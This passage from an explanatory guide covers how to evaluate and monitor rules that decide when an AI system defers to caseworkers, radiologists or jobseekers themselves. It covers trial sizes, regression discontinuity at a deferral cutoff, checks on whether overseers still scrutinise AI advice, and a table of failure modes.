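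The service can run a cheaper trial by leaving out people whom both rules treat alike. Both rules would let the model decide type C cases, so including those cases would add little information about how the rules differ. Among people in types A and B, the average difference is 0.75, and the trial needs only about 1,800 of them in each arm.

The smaller the difference between two deciders, the more people a trial needs to detect it. In type B, the caseworker beats free choice by 2.3, which takes about 190 people per arm to detect. In type A, free choice beats the caseworker by only 0.3, which takes about 11,000 per arm. A service that can't recruit that many may have to guess, but a wrong guess would lose only 0.3 per case.

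Randomising offices instead of people requires a larger sample, because people at the same office tend to have similar results. If differences between offices account for 2% of the variation in outcomes and each office contributes 100 people, the sample must be larger by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. The trial of the winning rule would then need about 12,000 people from 120 offices in each arm. A small agency may have to run the trial with other agencies.

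### Evaluating deferral without a trial

Some organisations can't randomise but already use a deferral rule with a clear cutoff. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives each scan a score for how much a radiologist would help, and defers every scan that scores at least 0.60. A scan at 0.601 is almost the same as one at 0.599, but a radiologist reads the first and the AI system reads the second. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the effect of deferral from such cases.

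Their method is called *regression discontinuity*. The hospital estimates how accuracy changes with the score on each side of the cutoff, and measures the jump between the two sides. If nothing else changes abruptly there, the jump equals

average of (radiologist's accuracy − AI system's accuracy) for scans at the cutoff.

For example, the error rate might be 12% just below the cutoff and 7% just above it, where scans go to a radiologist, so deferring scans at the cutoff prevents 5 errors per 100. If the hospital considers the radiologist time needed for 100 scans as bad as 2 errors, it should lower the cutoff and defer more. If deferring prevented only 1 error per 100, it should raise the cutoff. When radiologists have time for every scan worth deferring, the cutoff is in the right place if the benefit of preventing errors there equals the value of the radiologists' time.

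The jump doesn't show how far to move the cutoff, or whether the AI system should keep the scans that score 0.2. Moving the cutoff a long way would also change the radiologists' workload, and therefore their accuracy. With these error rates, the hospital would need at least 270 scans near the cutoff on each side for the difference to be twice its standard error.

The comparison fails if something else changes at 0.60. For example, if patients whose scans are deferred also get a better image, the hospital can't separate the effect of the image from that of the radiologist. It could also fail if staff who know the cutoff nudge certain patients' scores above it.

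A hospital can learn more if the AI system records an answer for every deferred scan. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the hospital can compare the AI system with the radiologist on all these scans, not only the ones near the cutoff. The hospital still won't know how radiologists would have read the scans that the AI system kept, unless it sends them a random sample of those scans. Such records help an employment service less, because it has no outcomes for the people it turned away from the course.

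### Monitoring the rule

The right assignment may change over time. In the training example, the model is the best decider for type C because the course suits 90% of people in that group. If a change in the job market reduces that share below 72.5% and people otherwise behave as before, jobseekers should choose for themselves.

A service can detect some of these changes by continuing to randomise a small share of cases. In the training example, choosing the decider at random in 5% of cases would lower the average value by only about 0.04 per case. With 20,000 cases a year, though, each decider would be randomly assigned only about 110 people of each type. The service could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more within a year, so it should watch other signs as well.

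A new model is a good reason to recalculate the whole assignment. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, replaced GPT-4o in their experiment. The share of statements that the best rule assigns to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving them would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Having people decide every statement with the new model's help would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

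To find out whether overseers still check the model's advice, a service can add files with deliberately wrong recommendations, provided someone corrects the decisions before they affect anyone. If a caseworker accepts the wrong recommendation in 27 of 30 such files, she isn't providing much of a check.

Free choice needs monitoring too. If more than one in ten of the type A jobseekers who want the course failed to return the form, letting them choose would be worth less than the caseworker's 2.6.

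| Failure | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A replaced model | The share of cases it defers jumps, or its errors move to other case types | Run the new model alongside the old one before it decides anything, then recalculate the assignment |
| Drifting cases | Outcomes stop matching predictions, for example when only 60% of people succeed where the model predicted 80% | Recalibrate the model and compare the deciders again |
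| Approval without scrutiny | Overseers accept wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones | Ask for their own view before showing the recommendation. If they still add nothing, let the AI system decide where the law allows it |
| Overloaded staff | Errors rise and time per case falls on busy days | Hire more staff or defer fewer cases, starting with those where a human helps least |
| People who stop choosing | More forms go unreturned, while those who enrol do as well as before | Record silence separately from refusal, send reminders, and change the default or the decider if that fails |
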